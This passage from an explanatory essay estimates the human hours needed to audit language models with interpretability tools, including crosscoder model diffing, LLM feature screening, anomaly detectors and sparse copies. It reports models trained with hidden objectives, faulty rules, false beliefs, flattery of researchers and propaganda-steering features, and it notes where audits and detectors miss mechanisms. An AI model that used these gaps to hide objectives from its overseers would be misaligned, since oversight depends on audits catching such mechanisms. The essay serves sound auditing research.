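Question-driven reading replaces some of the work it avoids with other work, starting with choosing the questions. The budget allows ten hours to form a hypothesis, but one team in the 2025 auditing game needed 31 researcher-hours to find the objective, and another failed after more than 70. The formula also takes the 20 questions as given, so it includes no time for finding questions nobody has thought of.

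An auditor who wants to know her detection rate must also audit models with planted behaviours. Auditing 20 of them at 50 hours each takes another 1,000 hours, which doubles the hours she budgeted. If she finds 15 of the 20 behaviours, her estimated detection rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 51% to 91%.

Someone also has to build the test models, which is easy to do badly. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, worked with models trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. Because a detector could do well just by noticing the name, they used 16 names of each kind and kept some back for testing. On several datasets, the models never learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. In one set of science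 questions, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones.

The case of chocolate in the soup showed that alternative explanations need to be checked, and checking them can take longer than finding the first explanation. The 20 hours of checks might be enough to test two rival explanations, in which case testing four would take 40 hours.

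Finally, the auditor has to repeat much of the work for each new model. A graph covers one prompt on one model, and in their review, Lindsey and colleagues leave automatic merging of graphs from several prompts to future work. Graphs are easy to produce. When the review appeared, users of Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' features, had generated more than 7,000. Reading them all at two hours each would take seven person-years. At 2,200 hours per model, a developer that releases five models a year would need 11,000 hours annually. Exhaustive readers have the same problem on a larger scale, since a new model has new features and many of the old labels may not apply.

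### What an absence question costs

The budget holds only if ten usable graphs are enough to answer a question. Ten may be enough to show that a mechanism exists, but failing to find it in ten graphs is weak evidence that it is absent, and there is no natural point at which to stop reading.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one speaker estimates that an explanation that captures less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text, measured from a very simple baseline, describes a model no better than GPT-3.5. The other thinks partial explanations can be useful, but still expects that explanations would have to meet "a 99.9% style bar" to rule out deception by listing features.

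If confirming that a mechanism is absent meant reading 99.9% of Haiku's features, an auditor would save 500 hours out of 500,000 and still leave 30,000 features unread. One question of this kind can therefore take nearly as long as exhaustive reading, however few other questions she asks.

A reader has much less to read if she makes a narrower claim, such as "fine-tuning did not add a mechanism of this kind", but she has to rely on an assumption about the part she skips. Several methods work this way.

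### Reading only what changed

Programmers reviewing a new version of a program usually read only the changes. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) use this comparison in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* to explain "model diffing", which looks for differences between the internals of two models. The two are often the same model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples).

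One tool for this is a crosscoder, which works like an SAE but learns a single set of features for both models. Each feature has two output vectors, *d*_old and *d*_new, which help to reconstruct the old and the new model's activity. The share

*r* = ‖*d*_new‖ / (‖*d*_old‖ + ‖*d*_new‖)

is about 0.5 if the feature matters equally in both models, and close to 1 if it matters only in the new one. A person can sort the features by this number and read only those at the extreme.

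Ordinary crosscoders often miss small changes. They can use only a limited number of features at a time, and the features that reconstruct most of the activity are the ones both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training in three ways to correct this:

- They reserved 80% of the features for differences between the models.
- They added a penalty for failing to predict the new model's activity minus the old model's, and allowed only the reserved features to make that prediction.
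- They had each model answer 100,000 prompts and ran both models on the resulting text, because the answers themselves reflect what fine-tuning changed.

Kassem and colleagues tested a crosscoder method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned to, for example, treat false claims about baking as true or give risky financial advice. Each crosscoder had about 17,000 to 20,000 features, which would take roughly 300 hours to label at one minute each. Kassem and colleagues examined only the top three. In all ten models, at least one of these features influenced the trained behaviour when they added or subtracted it. The best earlier crosscoder they tried succeeded on six models. An earlier study that used SAEs had searched about 1,000 features to find similar ones.

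They also compared a model with an identical copy of itself. All the reserved features had shares between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce a false difference. This is useful evidence, though it comes from a single pair. The paper also claims a false-positive rate of 0%, but that figure is a miss rate, because it counts models for which the method found no relevant feature. In most cases only the top feature had a consistent effect, so a reader would typically also spend time on two unhelpful ones.

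The researchers knew what each model had learned, which made it easier to recognise the right feature. In a blind test, a language model saw only two steered answers and some passages that activated the feature, and had to guess the purpose of the training. On three of the four types of model, it did about as well as an agent using a rival method. However, guesses were scored from 1 to 5, and a guess could score 2 just by naming the general topic.

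The rival method, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), is even simpler. The researchers ran the old and new models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their activity at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words and used them as steering vectors. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the words included "culinary", and steering made the model write about baking in response to unrelated prompts. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training and more than 30 times better at identifying details. A person would need to read only the agent's description.

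The researchers warn that narrow training may make this too easy, a concern that also applies to AuditBench. They suspect the traces are a form of overfitting, because mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed them. Auditors could therefore save less reading in the cases where they most need to.

Comparing two models also leaves unread everything they share, including any hidden objective that fine-tuning didn't change. Fine-tuning can also bring out something already in the original model. When Kassem and colleagues steered the original models with the feature they had found for bad advice, those models began to misbehave too. A developer who compares each release with the previous one therefore needs some other reason to trust the first model.

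### Letting a language model screen the features

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different developers, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Their crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 6,554 reserved for each model and the rest shared. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 218 hours to label both models' reserved features.

The researchers had Claude screen the features instead. For each feature, Claude read the ten passages that activated it most strongly, wrote a short explanation, and answered yes or no to whether the feature might relate to something harmful, such as censorship or deception. The researchers encouraged Claude to flag generously, and their examples of harmful features included one for advice to give up gluten, dairy or sugar. They then tested promising features by steering the models and scoring the results. They call this workflow "screen-and-verify".

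The screening found a feature in Qwen that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When the researchers strengthened it, the model produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and when they weakened it, the model answered more truthfully. They had expected something like this because of earlier work. They also found an unexpected feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which makes the model refuse to reproduce copyrighted material. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This second discovery is better evidence for screening, because a question-driven auditor might never have asked about copyright.

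Most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Some were inactive, and others had no clear meaning or no consistent effect. Results also varied between training runs. The broad feature for the Communist Party's positions appeared in all five runs, a feature for American exceptionalism in four, and some narrower features about Chinese politics in only two or three. Someone who ran the method once could easily have missed the narrower features.

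Screening mainly moves human effort from reading to checking. Suppose it flags one reserved feature in 20, or 655 across the two models. Reading their labels takes 11 hours, but testing them properly, at an hour each, takes 655. The labels can also be misleading. The automatic label for one feature in GPT-OSS-20B was about OpenAI in general, but steering showed that the feature makes the model claim to be ChatGPT.

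The same shift would happen if language models labelled all 30 million of Haiku's features. Instead of reading for 500,000 hours, people could check a random sample of 3,000 labels in 500 hours, at ten minutes each. If they found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one label in 1,000 was wrong. That would be good enough for many questions, but as many as 30,000 labels could still be wrong, and an auditor trying to rule out a mechanism wouldn't know whether a wrong label had made them miss it. Today's labels would also probably fail such a check. When a model used Jiralerspong and Bricken's labels to decide which passages activated a feature, it was right about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

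Someone who reads only the flagged features skips the 90% of features that both models share. They also skip features that look harmless individually, such as those that could combine to cause the AuditBench models to flatter Anthropic researchers.

### Flagging activity that nobody has explained

Mechanistic anomaly detection reduces reading further by giving up on explanation. Developers record a model's internal activity on inputs where they trust its behaviour, and then flag new inputs on which the activity looks unusual. A simple detector might count the SAE features that are active now but were never active on the trusted inputs. Another measures the distance

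√[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

where *x* is the new activity, and *μ* and Σ are the mean and covariance of the trusted activity. A difference counts for more in a direction in which the trusted activity hardly varies.

Johnston and colleagues tried many such detectors on Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The detectors learned from easy questions that the models answered correctly, then had to recognise when the models used the faulty rule on hard questions. Each detector's score was how often it rated a random faulty case as more unusual than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, but it had also learned from the test questions, without being told which cases were faulty. No detector worked for every model and task. Arithmetic was generally easier than other subjects, on which detectors for Llama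 averaged below 0.8 and many were close to guessing.

False alarms determine how much people have to read. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 involve a dangerous mechanism, and a detector flags all 100 along with 1% of the rest. People would have to investigate about 10,100 cases a day. At five minutes each, this would take more than 800 hours, nearly as much as the whole budget for 20 questions. The developer could block the flagged requests without reading them, but would then turn away about 10,000 harmless requests a day and learn nothing about why they looked unusual.

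The method also depends on the trusted examples. A detector trained on ordinary conversations with the audited version of Haiku would treat the feature for reward-model biases as normal, because the feature was active whatever the user asked. People can use the method without understanding the trusted activity, but they need good reason to believe it is harmless.

A detector may also measure the wrong thing. Sharkey and colleagues point out that current tools identify which features are active, while the mechanisms are in the model's weights. A familiar set of features could be active because of a new mechanism. They think detection may not need deep descriptions of mechanisms, but it does need a reliable way to tell them apart.

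### Explaining one slice through a sparse copy

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests using the weight-sparse models described earlier to explain a small part of an existing model's behaviour, which could suit an auditor who wants to explain only one kind of behaviour. Researchers would choose a narrow set of inputs, such as requests that the model should refuse. They would then train a sparse model on those inputs, connect it to the original with bridges like those that Gao and colleagues tested, and check that changing a circuit in the sparse model changes the original's behaviour as predicted.

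A second option in the essay is to make only part of a network sparse and use gradient routing, a training method that controls which part of a network learns from which data. The behaviour of interest would then be in the sparse part, which people can read.

Gao and colleagues needed one eight-hour researcher-day per circuit. At that rate, circuits for 20 tasks would take 160 hours, compared with 1,000 in the question-driven budget. But they chose circuits that looked simple, and they tested a bridge only on quotation marks in a small model. The essay describes extending this work to a slice of an existing model as plausible, but a slice containing refusals would be much harder.

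Reading the sparse copy doesn't show how the original model handles inputs outside the slice. Even within the slice, the original may use a mechanism that the bridges don't carry across, so the copy could give the same answers for different reasons. The auditor can reduce this risk by testing the original, which again adds checking time.

A mathematician commenting on the essay asks whether researchers could explain a model on each of many small sets of inputs and still have no explanation of the whole model. If so, a developer could in principle cover everything that matters with enough of these sets, but would have to work out which set each new request belongs to. An attacker could also look for requests that none of the sets cover.

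### How much of a model matters on one input?

All these methods would be more promising if a model used only a small part of itself on any one input. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* for ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using about 5,000 Wikipedia passages. They treated each model as a network of connections between its internal states, with separate connections for what each attention head moves from one token to another. They scored each connection by dividing its size by the total size of all connections into the same point. Working backwards from the final prediction, they repeatedly added the highest-scoring available connection until they had a chosen number of connections. They then switched off all the others and ran the model again.

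To measure the damage, they compared the two sets of next-token probabilities using

½ × Σ |*P*(*t*) − *P̂*(*t*)|

where *P*(*t*) is the full model's probability for token *t* and *P̂*(*t*) is the reduced model's. The result is 0 if the two agree completely and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely next token, and about 1% recovered the tokens that make up the top 40% to 60% of the probability. Going beyond 60% took roughly ten times as many connections.

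The part that matters is a small share of the model but still a lot for a person to read. For an input of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has 5,022,103 connections. At an illustrative one minute each, reading 0.1% of them would take about 84 hours, and reading 1% would take about 840. Each connection can also carry many features at once, so one minute is a low estimate. An attribution graph takes only two hours to read because pruning and grouping have already removed most of the detail.

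A reader could reuse some of this work on other inputs. At the 0.1% level, the components used on two random inputs overlapped by about half. In one Qwen model, the most frequently used 20% of components accounted for 80% of the connections. But the same attention head can do different things on different inputs, so a reader who recognises a head may still not know what it is doing on a new input.

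The study gives only a rough estimate of how much a person would have to read. A large connection isn't necessarily important, and Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no direct guarantee about causes. It finds a group of connections that is enough to reproduce a prediction, but a better method might find a smaller group. The connections left out may still play a part, because some of them could be backups.

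The small core also seems to handle the easier part of the task. It lies mostly in the early layers, and Kervadec and colleagues suggest it captures simple regularities such as word frequency. Models tended to need more connections when their predictions were less certain or when the most likely word was rare, though these correlations were modest.

This matters for safety because a chatbot usually picks its next token at random according to the probabilities, so a continuation with a 1% chance will appear often in a million conversations. The core that recovers the most likely token may not show where that 1% comes from. If explaining it took 10% of the connections, reading them for one 100-token prompt at one minute each would take more than 8,000 hours, about eight times the budget for all 20 questions.
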